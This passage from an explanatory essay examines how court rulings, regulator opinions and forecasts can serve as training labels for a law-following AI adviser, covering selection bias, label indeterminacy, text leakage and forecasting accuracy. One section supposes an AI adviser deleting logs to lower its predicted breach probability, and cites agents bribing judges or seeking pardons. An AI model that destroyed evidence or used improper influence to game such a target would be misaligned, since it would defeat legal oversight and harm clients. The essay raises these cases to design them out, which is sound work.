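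| Federal Election Commission, in an advisory opinion | Whether a planned activity complies with campaign finance law | The commission, in its dealings with the requester and anyone in materially the same position |

District courts produce the most rulings on facts like the AI adviser's, so they are the easiest courts for a model to learn from. But one district judge's decision does not bind another, even in the same courthouse, and judges vary in how they rule.

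An appeals court's ruling carries more authority, but it often doesn't answer the developer's question. Appeals judges reconsider questions of law from scratch but usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. Affirming a judgment may therefore mean only that the trial judge was entitled to reach it. In the Commonwealth case, the district judge found a breach, and the appeals judges thought a jury could decide either way. A developer who recorded their ruling as "no breach" would teach the model something the appeals court never held.

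The Supreme Court has the most authority but provides the least data, because it hears only about sixty cases a year. It chooses them largely because they are difficult, and it would almost certainly not hear a dispute over one fund recommendation. Higher courts also sometimes reverse lower ones, as when the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights departs from an ordinary Chamber's ruling, so "the court" may have given two answers to the same case.

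A sensible compromise for the AI adviser is to take the rule from the appeals court and its application from the district courts. Whether a link can ever count as full and fair disclosure is a question of law, on which one published appeals opinion outweighs many district court rulings. District courts far more often see the kind of details that determine whether this link was good enough. The resolver is then a district court that correctly follows the appeals court above it.

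### Regulators that answer in advance

US federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions, but some regulators do, which makes those regulators attractive resolvers for a system that has to decide before it acts. Their answers also come with a written description of the facts. But the person asking supplies that description, and any protection the answer gives usually disappears if the description was incomplete or false.

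The three kinds of answer in the table differ as labels, and a no-action letter is the weakest. In it, SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement, which they may do without deciding whether the plan is lawful. The commissioners can still disagree, and a client can still sue. A model trained on these letters learns when the staff would leave a firm alone, which is closer to the chance of a sanction than to the ruling probability. Lawyers also often withdraw a request when they expect a refusal, so the published letters probably make the staff look more permissive than they are.

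In a private letter ruling, the tax service applies tax law to the facts of the taxpayer who requested it, whose position it might otherwise challenge. That taxpayer can normally rely on the ruling, but other taxpayers can't cite it as precedent. As training labels, these rulings show how the tax service reads the law, but a court may read it differently.

A Federal Election Commission advisory opinion protects the person who requested it and anyone else who relies on it in good faith, provided that their activity is materially indistinguishable from the one described. The inspector general of the US health department issues narrower opinions on payments that might be illegal kickbacks, which bind only the department and the person who asked. A developer needs labels that work more like the Commission's opinions, because a label is only useful if it carries over to similar facts.

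A regulator is a reasonable resolver when its answer is effectively final for the person who has to act, as with a tax ruling. It is less suitable for the AI adviser, because since 2024 US federal courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The SEC's opinion of the disclosure link would therefore only be evidence of how a court would rule.

### Questions that no court will hear

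Many legal questions go unanswered only because too little money is at stake. Even if no client has ever sued over a $40 commission, a model can learn from suits over larger ones, and it is fairly easy to imagine the small case argued to judgment.

Courts cannot rule on some other questions because no one with standing brings them. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the court could remedy. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over the bombing of Yugoslavia for lack of standing, so it did not decide whether the president had needed congressional approval. Because of questions like this one, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the executive branch seldom reach a court.

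The president can settle legal questions within the executive branch by issuing interpretations that bind the whole branch. In practice, the attorney general holds this power and delegates most of it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of lawyers in the Justice Department. A developer could train a model to predict this office's opinions.

That would be a poor choice for an agent meant to prevent abuses of power, because the office's lawyers work for the president whose conduct they are judging. O'Keefe and colleagues want government agents to obey the law partly because a would-be dictator now needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. An agent trained to predict the president's own lawyers would refuse an order only when it expected them to find the order illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring agents to reject the office's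 interpretations might intrude on the president's authority. Where no court will ever rule, the views of lawyers outside the government may be the better target.

### Influence that a prediction must ignore

A system that can act in the world can change the ruling it is predicting. O'Keefe and colleagues say a law-following agent must not take into account, for example, that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, illegally hide evidence, commit perjury, or persuade the president to pardon it. Any of these might change how a case ends, but none of them makes the conduct lawful. They would also say that a federal court predicting how a state's highest court would rule shouldn't take into account that the swing judge is easy to bribe.

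Suppose the AI adviser can delete the logs showing that nobody opens the link, and that a court without the logs would find breach in only 30% of cases. If the model predicts the ruling at the trial that would actually take place, recommending the fund gets a predicted probability of breach of 0.8 if the adviser keeps the logs and 0.3 if it deletes them. Training the adviser to lower that probability then rewards it for destroying evidence. If the model instead predicts how a court that has seen the logs would rule, deleting them gains the adviser nothing.

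Unlike the other examples, a pardon removes a punishment or prevents a trial without changing what a court would have decided. The condition that the case is argued to judgment therefore already excludes pardons. A presidential pardon also wouldn't help the investment firm, because it covers federal crimes and not civil liability.

Past rulings cannot fully satisfy the "no improper influence" condition. A developer can remove cases in which someone later proved bribery or perjury, but undetected perjury looks like honest testimony in the record, so the rulings it influenced stay in the labels.

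### Predictors that improve accuracy and spoil the target

Lawful proceedings are also open to influences that have nothing to do with the law. The economist Daniel Chen distinguishes the factors that should affect a judge's decision from those that do but shouldn't. By his test, two people should not be treated differently only because of something neither could control. Chen found that US asylum judges were more lenient before lunch and towards the end of the day. They were also one to two percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous application.

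Chen and colleagues studied about half a million asylum decisions, using a model that predicted the outcomes with 80% accuracy. Most of its predictive power came from trends over time and characteristics of the judge, and only about a third came from information about the case, the court and the news. The model was still 78% accurate when it used only information available on the day the case opened, before the judge had heard the case.

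Accuracy and a good target can also conflict in the running example. Suppose a court has two judges and assigns cases to them at random. One finds breach in 95% of cases like this and the other in 65%. A model that doesn't know the judge does best by outputting 0.80, for an expected Brier score of 0.16. A model that knows the judge can output 0.95 or 0.65, which lowers the expected score to 0.1375. The second model is more accurate, but it gives the firm two answers about whether one recommendation is legal. A litigant deciding whether to settle would want the second model, but an adviser deciding what it may lawfully recommend should use the first.

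Removing judges' names from the data is enough when cases are assigned at random, but it can mislead otherwise. If the stricter judge hears most of the cases about linked disclosures, a model trained without names will learn the judge's strictness as an effect of the links. It is better to include the judge during training, so that the model can separate the two effects, and then average its outputs over all the court's judges before using them.

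Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges on a court share, such as giving less weight to testimony from poorer clients. A developer who knows about the bias can compute the output as if every client had the same income, but only where income is legally irrelevant. Income is often relevant in cases about investment advice, because suitable advice depends on the client's finances.

Some factors, such as how a judge interprets statutes, are also hard to classify. Nobody defends the time of day as a reason for a ruling, but reading a statute literally and reading it in light of its purpose are both accepted legal methods. A developer who trains on predicted rulings mostly gives up the choice between such methods and takes whatever mixture the court's judges use.

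### France's ban on profiling judges

French law restricts one of these predictors. Since a justice reform of 23 March 2019, nobody may reuse the names of judges or court clerks from published rulings with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they do their work. Breaking this ban is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000.

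The same reform left judges' names in the published rulings unless publication would endanger someone's safety or privacy. A judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), wanted the names of all judges and clerks removed, as in Luxembourg. A government working group largely agreed in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), citing insults and threats against named judges on social media. The group also proposed removing lawyers' names and offering professional users fuller versions of the rulings under licence. Its draft of the new statute kept the profiling ban.

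A criminal justice bill then included an article to remove judges' names from rulings. *Amendement N° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026) proposed deleting the article on the ground that open publication of rulings serves the public interest, and the deputies adopted the amendment. In the final text from the Sénat, the part on protecting justice professionals contains no such measure. The bill became law on 23 July 2026 and left the 2019 arrangement in place, under which rulings carry judges' names but nobody may use those names for profiling.

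A developer may therefore predict what a French court would decide, but may not use the judge's name to do so. The ban probably also rules out the averaging method, because the model would have to estimate each judge's tendencies during training even if it never revealed them. The ban also covers comparing named judges to measure how much their rulings differ. Even with names removed, a model may still learn a particular judge's tendencies, since in a small court the place, date and type of case can be enough to identify who decided it.

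## How do court decisions become training labels, and what do they leave out?

The ruling probability assumes that someone brings the case, that nobody settles and that the court sees all the facts. Few disputes meet those conditions. Many end before a judge decides whether the defendant did wrong, and those that produce a ruling are not a random sample of all disputes. A developer who uses rulings as labels needs to know which disputes are missing and how judges came to describe the facts in the rulings they have.

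### From conduct to published opinion

Clients rarely sue over a commission they don't know about or a loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, so few claims about well-hidden breaches or small accounts reach a court.

Courts dismiss many claims without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, for example because the claimant missed a deadline. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, processed 41,700 applications in 2020 and dismissed 37,289 of them as inadmissible, according to *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021). It ruled on 762 cases, which covered 1,901 applications. A dismissal for lateness doesn't show whether a state violated anyone's rights, but it can easily end up in a dataset as "no violation".

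Settlement removes many of the claims that survive. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) followed 102,721 civil cases filed in US state and federal courts between 1996 and 2022. Plaintiffs won 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%. The losses are ambiguous as labels because they include procedural dismissals. The paper also cites research showing that the codes courts use to record how a case ended are often wrong. For example, a program might record the consent judgment in the Commonwealth case as a win for the SEC, even though the parties had settled.

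A case that reaches judgment may contain several rulings. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected UK Employment Tribunal decisions for *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, and the average judgment resolved 2.5 separate claims. If a client wins a claim about disclosure but loses one about whether a fund was suitable, a single label for the whole case will be wrong about one of those claims.

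The losing side then decides whether to appeal, which depends on its money and its chances as well as on whether the ruling was correct. If it doesn't appeal, nobody learns how the higher court would have ruled. Many courts also publish only some of their decisions. At the European Court, single judges decide most inadmissible cases, and those decisions do not appear in the public database. Routine cases are therefore much rarer in the data than in the court's caseload.

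### Which disputes go to trial

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered an explanation of why some disputes go to trial while most settle. Suppose a client sues the investment firm for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The client will accept any offer worth more than her expected award minus her costs. The firm will pay anything up to its expected loss plus its own costs. Some amount will therefore suit them both unless the client's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the firm's estimate by more than

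(15,000 + 15,000) / 100,000 = 0.30

Both sides misjudge the strength of the case a little, and this matters most when the case is close. Suppose each errs in its own favour by half a standard deviation on a bell curve. In a borderline case, the client puts her chance of winning at 69% and the firm puts it at 31%. The gap is 38 percentage points, so they go to trial. In a case two standard deviations past the borderline, the same errors produce estimates of 99% and 93%, so the two sides settle.

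The table applies this to 1,000 invented disputes about linked disclosures. A few clear cases still go to trial because people sometimes make larger mistakes.

| Kind of dispute | Disputes | Share tried | Trials | Breach rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear breach | 700 | 2% | 14 | 14 |
| Borderline | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Clearly lawful | 100 | 2% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.6% | 56 | 34 |

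If the court tried all 1,000 disputes, it would find a breach in 800 of them, which matches the ruling probability of 0.8 in the running example. It actually tries 56 and finds a breach in 34 of those, or 61%. If no clear case went to trial, the figure would be 50%. Priest and Klein's most famous prediction is that plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as trials become rarer, whatever the legal standard.

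The size of this distortion depends on what the case descriptions contain. If they show whether a breach was clear or borderline, the model can learn the right frequency for each kind, although it has only two examples of clearly lawful conduct. If every description says only that the firm disclosed its commission in a linked document, the model learns 0.61 instead of the correct 0.80. Most of the distortion comes from facts that the parties knew when they decided whether to settle but that the dataset omits.

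In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee review the research that followed. The basic claim that litigated disputes are not a random sample holds under nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence confirms it. Most other models do not support the 50% prediction. Chang tested the theory on about half a million observations from Taiwan and found strongly suggestive evidence for it. Stiglitz (2026) has tested it using forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions.

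A rival theory assumes that one side has private information. Suppose the firm has seen its logs of how often clients open the link, and the client has not. The firm will settle when the logs look bad and go to trial when they look good, so it will win most of the cases that are tried. As *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* explains, win rates then move towards 0% or 100% as trials become rarer, instead of towards 50%. A developer therefore can't fix the labels with a standard correction, because even the direction of the error depends on what each side knew.

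Courts also issue rulings without a trial. Lera and colleagues trained a model to forecast whether each case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement, and used the spread of its forecast to measure how uncertain the case was. About a quarter of the filings with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to middling uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the most uncertain filings. Some of the clearest cases probably end in a ruling because the defendant never responds or the judge dismisses a hopeless claim. Court records may therefore contain many easy cases as well as very hard ones. But part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a highly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss.

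### Cases without a knowable label

Leaving settled cases out of the data biases the sample, but a developer who includes them has to assign labels that nobody knows. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call this labeling problem label indeterminacy. The true label is unknowable because somebody's decision, such as a settlement or a choice not to appeal, fixed the recorded outcome. This problem is separate from the dispute between Hart and Dworkin over whether hard cases have right answers, because even if Dworkin is right that they do, nobody can observe how a court would have ruled on a case that settled.

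Bail is the standard example of the selective labels problem. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will return for trial, but if the judge orders detention, nobody finds out. A model trained only on released defendants learns from people whom judges already considered safe. If the developer instead labels every detained person "would not have returned", the model learns to copy past detention decisions, including any bias in them.

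Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of such cases matters, using European Court rulings on the right to a fair trial. Seven-judge Chambers decide most of the court's cases. A few go to the Grand Chamber, whose seventeen judges have the final word. The dataset contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases. The researchers chose the Grand Chamber as the resolver. This made the label of every Chamber case indeterminate, because the Grand Chamber might have ruled differently.

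They then compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. Each method produced seven training sets, 63 in all, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They trained the same kind of language model on each set, using cases decided before 2015, and tested it on later ones. They scored the predictions against the outcomes using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is hard to inflate by always giving the more common answer. Multiplied by 100, it runs from −100 to 100, and random guessing scores about 0. The table gives each method's average score and, for the Grand Chamber cases, the standard deviation across the seven training sets in brackets.

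| Treatment of Chamber cases | What it assumes | Score on Grand Chamber cases | Score on Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling (the usual method) | The Grand Chamber would have agreed | −4.67 (6.10) | 14.43 |
| Leave them out | They are missing at random | 18.74 (19.96) | 0.14 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | Any case could have reached the Grand Chamber, and the data show everything that affected which ones did | 23.11 (17.36) | 1.23 |
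| Copy the ruling in the most similar Grand Chamber case | Cases with similar texts get the same ruling | 5.49 (10.97) | 9.10 |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | All the votes are equally valid | −5.86 (14.71) | 16.17 |
| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | The average vote is meaningful | 1.89 (17.31) | 14.47 |
| Label a violation if any judge voted for one | Judges who vote for a violation are right | 1.42 (19.20) | 11.58 |
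| Label no violation if any judge voted against one | Judges who vote against a violation are right | 3.86 (16.55) | 14.37 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | Unanimous rulings are correct | 1.29 (13.40) | 15.15 |

The usual method did no better than guessing on Grand Chamber cases, while the weighted method that used only Grand Chamber rulings scored highest. These scores don't reliably rank the methods, because the Grand Chamber test set had only 34 cases. With so few, chance typically moves a single model's score by about 17 points. Averaging seven models removes only some of that noise, because all seven were tested on the same cases. The standard deviations are also nearly as large as the highest scores. Steging and Zbiegień do not recommend any of the methods, since each relies on an assumption that nobody can check.

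For one Chamber case, the average prediction of a violation was 0.93 when the training labels counted any vote for a violation, and 0.02 when the training data kept only unanimous cases. A second case showed an equally large gap between two methods. The researchers examined both cases and found no clear reason for the gaps. They chose these cases as illustrations, so typical gaps may be smaller, and models with so little skill can be expected to disagree. Still, two developers could start from the same court records and give the investment firm opposite advice.

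Whether a label is indeterminate depends on the resolver. If the developer wants to predict Chambers, a Chamber's ruling is the right label. For the AI adviser, an unappealed district court ruling is a usable label for how judges apply the rule to particular facts, but it is much weaker evidence of what the rule is, because the appeals court might have disagreed.

### Facts written after the ruling

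Most models in this field read the facts as the court described them in its judgment. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. In outcome identification, a program finds the verdict in a text that states it. In outcome-based judgement categorisation, it sorts judgments by outcome using text that remains after the verdict is removed. In outcome forecasting, it predicts the outcome using only material that existed before the decision. An AI adviser has to forecast because it must act before any court has written anything.

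Very few researchers have worked on forecasting court decisions. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict decisions and found that only 12 (about 7%) used data suitable for doing so. Many of the others reported accuracy above 90%.

The facts in a judgment can reveal the verdict even after the verdict itself is removed, because judges write the facts to fit the decision. The two sides usually give different accounts of what happened, and the court has to choose between them. It also leaves out whatever it considers legally irrelevant. If a court finds that the investment firm breached its duty, it might write that the firm "placed its commission behind a link that almost no client opened". If it rules for the firm, it might write that the client "received the disclosure document and chose not to read it". Both sentences describe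 the same event and neither mentions the verdict, but a model could easily learn which verdict each one goes with.

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the effect by predicting the outcomes of the same European Court cases twice, once from the facts section of the final judgment and once from a summary of the complaint that the court had sent to the government, often years earlier. For cases decided in 2019, their best model reached an F-score of 0.92 on the judgments, while the same kind of model scored 0.64 on the earlier summaries. (The F-score used here runs from 0 to 1 and gives both outcomes equal weight.) The judgments were slightly longer, but shortening them hardly changed the score of a simpler model, so length doesn't seem to explain the difference. The gap appeared for every year from 2016 to 2019 but disappeared in 2020, when scores on the judgments fell sharply for reasons the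 researchers could not find.

The leak probably explains only part of the drop from 0.92 to 0.64. The early summaries give only the applicant's side, while the judgments also draw on the state's reply, which a forecaster would legitimately want. Watson and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using one set of texts and removing suspicious phrases from it. They collected 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal and gave their models a short description of each claim with a summary of the facts. A language model then flagged 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases in the data as likely to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to".

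A model that saw only those 200 giveaway phrases scored 0.56, while the same kind of model using all 5,000 phrases scored 0.62. Two legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. But when Watson and colleagues removed the giveaway phrases and retrained the 5,000-phrase model, its score fell only to 0.616. They conclude that judgments remain usable as training data if developers check them for leaks.

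That conclusion may be too optimistic. The flagged phrases were a rough selection. On a sample of 30, the language model's choices matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, while the professor and a doctoral student agreed on 73%. Other telling phrases must have remained in the data, and the model may have relied on those instead. The experiment shows that the 200 phrases were not essential to the score, but it does not show that the rest of the score came from legally relevant facts.

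Medvedeva and McBride accept that judgments can be useful for training, but insist that developers test their models on material from before the decision. For the AI adviser, that material could be complaints and the firm's own records, which are closer to the information the adviser has when it makes a recommendation.

### Cues with no legal meaning

A model can also score well by using document features unrelated to the dispute. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found several of these in a widely used collection of about 11,000 cases. Of its roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were inadmissible but were labelled "non-violation", even though the court had not examined their merits. Inadmissible decisions also have a different layout. Their facts usually open with a standard sentence naming the applicant and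 the applicant's lawyer, and their paragraph numbers are lower because no separate section on procedure comes first.

The models used these differences in layout. When the researchers removed paragraph numbers from the test cases, the F-score of a model trained on numbered text fell from 0.81 to 0.51. Adding the word "represented", which belongs to the standard sentence, to the facts of a violation case could flip the prediction to "non-violation". The models also relied on the length of the facts and on which state was the defendant. A high score on this dataset therefore partly reflected how well a model recognised a type of document.

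Some of these misleading cues are easy to remove. A model trained without paragraph numbers scored 0.83, slightly better than the original. For subtler cues, the researchers had a legal expert identify predictive words with no legal relevance. They then used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the unwanted feature from the main model's internal representation of the case, and the main model is trained to make that prediction fail.

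To see whether this helped, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced each model with those that the expert considered relevant. On the task of predicting whether there was any violation, 30% of the original model's paragraphs matched the expert's choices, compared with 34% after all the corrections and 28% for paragraphs picked at random. The corrected model still relied mostly on passages the expert had not chosen, even though its F-score was 0.82. One expert's choices are an imperfect standard, and methods for finding what influenced a model are uncertain. But an F-score can't show whether a model has learned anything that would carry over to an investment firm's logs, which have no paragraph numbers or standard opening sentence.

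### Fiduciary labels from court opinions

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tried to produce the kind of labels the AI adviser would need. The project started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model divided each opinion into steps, each with a situation, an action someone took, and a "legal reward", meaning whether the court's view of the action was positive, negative or unclear. After the model filtered out weak results, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

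This design has an advantage over recording who won. One opinion can supply several labels, each attached to a particular act, which is what an adviser needs to know about. Nay then showed models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. An OpenAI model from late 2022 was right 78% of the time, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

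One published example, similar to the running example, describes a bank that filled its employees' retirement plan with its own expensive, poorly performing funds. The label for adding those funds is "negative", but three of the six steps begin with "Plaintiffs allege". When a US court decides whether a lawsuit may go ahead, it usually has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so it may write that certain conduct would be a breach without finding that the conduct took place. A label from such an opinion can still teach a model how courts judge the conduct as described, provided the developer doesn't treat the label as a finding about what the bank did.

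The wording of the steps also gives away their labels. For example, the action "failed to monitor the Plan's investments" is labeled "negative", and a model could get this right from the word "failed" without knowing anything about fiduciary duty. An AI adviser's own log would instead record the date the adviser last reviewed the fund's fees, and the model would have to work out whether it reviewed them often enough.

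The model that achieved the 78% figure had also written the labels, so it may have done well partly because it recognised its own way of summarising opinions. Paralegals had not finished checking the labels when Nay reported the results. Watson and colleagues warn that a language model's original training data may include the cases it is asked to predict, or later commentary on them. Nay argues that the models could not have memorised the answers because the dataset was not online, but court opinions are often public.

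Nay's test also left out every step on which the court's view was unclear. This makes accuracy easy to calculate, but the test would probably have excluded an opinion like the one in the Commonwealth appeal, which left the question to a jury.

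## How well can people and models predict courts?

Training a model on rulings is only worthwhile if it can learn to predict them from facts available beforehand. Much of the evidence on this comes from the US Supreme Court, which usually either affirms or reverses a lower court's decision, so a forecast is plainly right or wrong. The justices choose their own cases and have little reason to take one just to agree with the court below. Feldman (2026) reports in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that the Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side asking it to overturn a decision, at least 66% of the time. Someone who predicted reversal in every case would therefore look fairly skilled, so an accuracy figure means little without this base rate.

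### Six facts against 83 experts

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared the predictions of a simple statistical model with those of legal experts for every case argued in the 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the decision below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. It was trained on earlier terms with the same nine justices. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, and each predicted only cases in their own field. All the predictions came before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers.

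The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59%. Taking the majority answer among the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. If the reversal rate that term was typical, always guessing reversal would have beaten the average expert and scored about nine points below the model.

The two methods predicted individual justices' votes about equally well, with 67% to 68% accuracy. A forecaster can miss two votes in an 8–1 case and still predict the winner, but missing one vote in a 5–4 case can make the predicted outcome wrong. In a companion paper, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, Martin, Quinn and Ruger attribute the model's advantage in predicting outcomes largely to its better forecasts for the five most conservative justices, including Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The experts did best on the justices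 at the ideological extremes and had trouble with those in the centre. They also did comparatively well in cases about judicial power, while the model did best in cases about economic activity. These results cover a single term, but they are a reason not to assume that people who know the law well can forecast rulings well.

### Lawyers and their own cases

Practising lawyers often forecast outcomes, usually for a client. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) asked lawyers across the United States to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and gave the probability of getting at least that result. The researchers called back after the trial date, and their final sample was 481 lawyers, 70% of them in civil cases.

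UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that lawyers who put their chances of reaching their goals between 86% and 100% reached them only 70% of the time. Lawyers with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before naming a probability didn't help either.

Each lawyer set a personal goal that a good settlement could meet, so these figures don't measure how well lawyers forecast rulings. There is also no common base rate to compare them with. Of the 859 lawyers who completed the first survey, the study lost 331 because their trials were postponed past its end, and slow cases may differ from quick ones. The lawyers were probably overconfident because they have a duty to argue for their clients, need to sound confident to attract them, and want to win. A lawyer with no client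 in the dispute has fewer reasons to be optimistic, so a developer who wants expert forecasts as labels should probably ask lawyers outside the case.

Overconfident forecasts still contain information. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study in which criminal lawyers who expressed high confidence succeeded more often than those who expressed less. A developer can correct overconfident forecasts with enough resolved cases to learn, for example, that predictions made with 90% confidence come true about 70% of the time.

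### Two centuries of votes

The model from the 2002 contest depended on a particular set of nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted one that would keep working when justices retired, died or sat out a case. They used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of simple questions about the case. The forest changed over time and predicted each decision using only earlier data. According to the results quoted in Eliot (2020), *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, the model correctly predicted 70.2% of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015. Over the last century of the data, it beat a simple baseline, which the researchers had tuned with hindsight, by nearly 5%.

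Crowds of people did better. In 2009 Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers, had launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league where anyone could predict the justices' votes. He recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right. That figure somewhat overstates their skill, because a few people in a large league will score well by luck. The score of the whole crowd is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on picking out the best players afterwards. In *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, the same three researchers analysed more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 participants.

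### A language model that learned the justices

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) tried to use a language model to predict the Supreme Court more accurately than the crowd. Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the Court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The data, including the test term, cover about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes.

Other language models first condensed each case's lower court decision, briefs and oral argument transcript into a structured summary. The summary covers the legal stakes, the court the case came from, and how often and in what tone each justice questioned each side. The trained model takes this summary and a justice's name, and outputs the probability that the justice will vote to reverse. It is trained with cross-entropy loss against the justice's actual vote.

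A simulation then combines the nine justices' probabilities into one probability of reversal by drawing a vote for each justice 10,000 times and counting how often the majority reverses. Justices tend to vote together in the same case, so the draws include a shared shock. If each justice had a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a reversal would be 73% with independent votes and 60% if all nine always voted the same way.

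Stiglitz kept the 2024 term out of training. An earlier model by Kaufman and colleagues correctly predicted 74% of cases using information from oral argument, but they had split cases randomly between training and test sets. A model tested that way can learn a term's general tendencies from other cases in the same term. Stiglitz also left out press commentary and the date of the decision, because a long wait can reveal that the justices are divided. Llama 3.1 came out before the term began, so it couldn't have memorised the rulings. The models that wrote the summaries could still have leaked the outcomes if their training data extended past the decisions.

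The table gives the results for the 2024 term. Stiglitz re-ran the older models on it, with some simplifications.

| Forecaster | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | about 80% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 75% | 68% |
| The same, using only facts known at oral argument | 73% | 68% |
| Six-fact model of Ruger and colleagues | 72% | 68% |
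| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

The test covered 56 cases, and the Court reversed in 41 of them. The model got 46 right, five more than always guessing reversal would have and about three more than the crowd. The standard error of the model's 82% accuracy is about five percentage points, so the crowd could easily do better in another term. The crowd's members had the advantage of being able to read commentary and change their forecasts until the decision came out, so the model's narrow lead on cases is more impressive and its loss on votes counts less against it.

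Most of the model's mistakes came from predicting too many reversals. It correctly predicted 7 of the 15 affirmances, but only one of the six unanimous ones. When a case provided little useful information, the model seems to have relied on the base rate.

Stiglitz's probabilities are more useful here than the accuracy figures because the training target is itself a probability. The average calibration error on votes was 0.058, meaning that stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about six percentage points on average. The Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the vote score with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, which is an easy baseline to beat. Giving every vote the term's actual reversal rate of 65% would have scored 0.23, and the equivalent for cases is 0.20. The model beat both of these scores, by a modest margin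 for cases.

The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. A perfectly calibrated model would usually make some mistakes at that level, so this one was either slightly underconfident or lucky that term.

### Close cases and oral argument

Calibrated forecasts offer another way to test Priest and Klein's theory that the disputes people litigate to the end tend to be close. Earlier tests mostly used win rates, but a set of cases that was half certain wins and half certain losses would have a 50% win rate even though none was close. Forecasts made before the ruling can distinguish such cases from close ones.

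Stiglitz found that the predicted chances of reversal were concentrated a little above 50%, with an average of about 65% and very few near 0 or 100%. Stiglitz reads this as broad support for the theory and attributes the upward shift to the justices' habit of picking cases they want to reverse. But a model that could barely tell cases apart would also give nearly all of them a probability close to 65%, the base rate, and would be well calibrated. The forecasts were better than that, but not by enough to show how much of the clustering reflects close cases and how much reflects the model's inability to tell cases apart. Stiglitz suggests comparing forecasts for cases that went on to the Supreme Court with forecasts for cases that ended in the appeals courts, which would be a better test.

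Oral argument transcripts improved the predictions considerably. When Stiglitz trained a second model on the same cases without them, accuracy fell from 74% to 70% of votes and from 82% to 71% of cases. The second model got 40 of 56 cases right, one fewer than the constant guess would have. Transcripts added ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but almost nothing for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Some justices may reveal how they will vote when they ask questions.

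This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model before acting. An investment firm deciding where to put its disclosure, for example, has no transcript of judges questioning its lawyers. In this one term, a model without the transcripts had some ability to predict individual votes but predicted the winner no better than a constant guess.

### General models on close appeals

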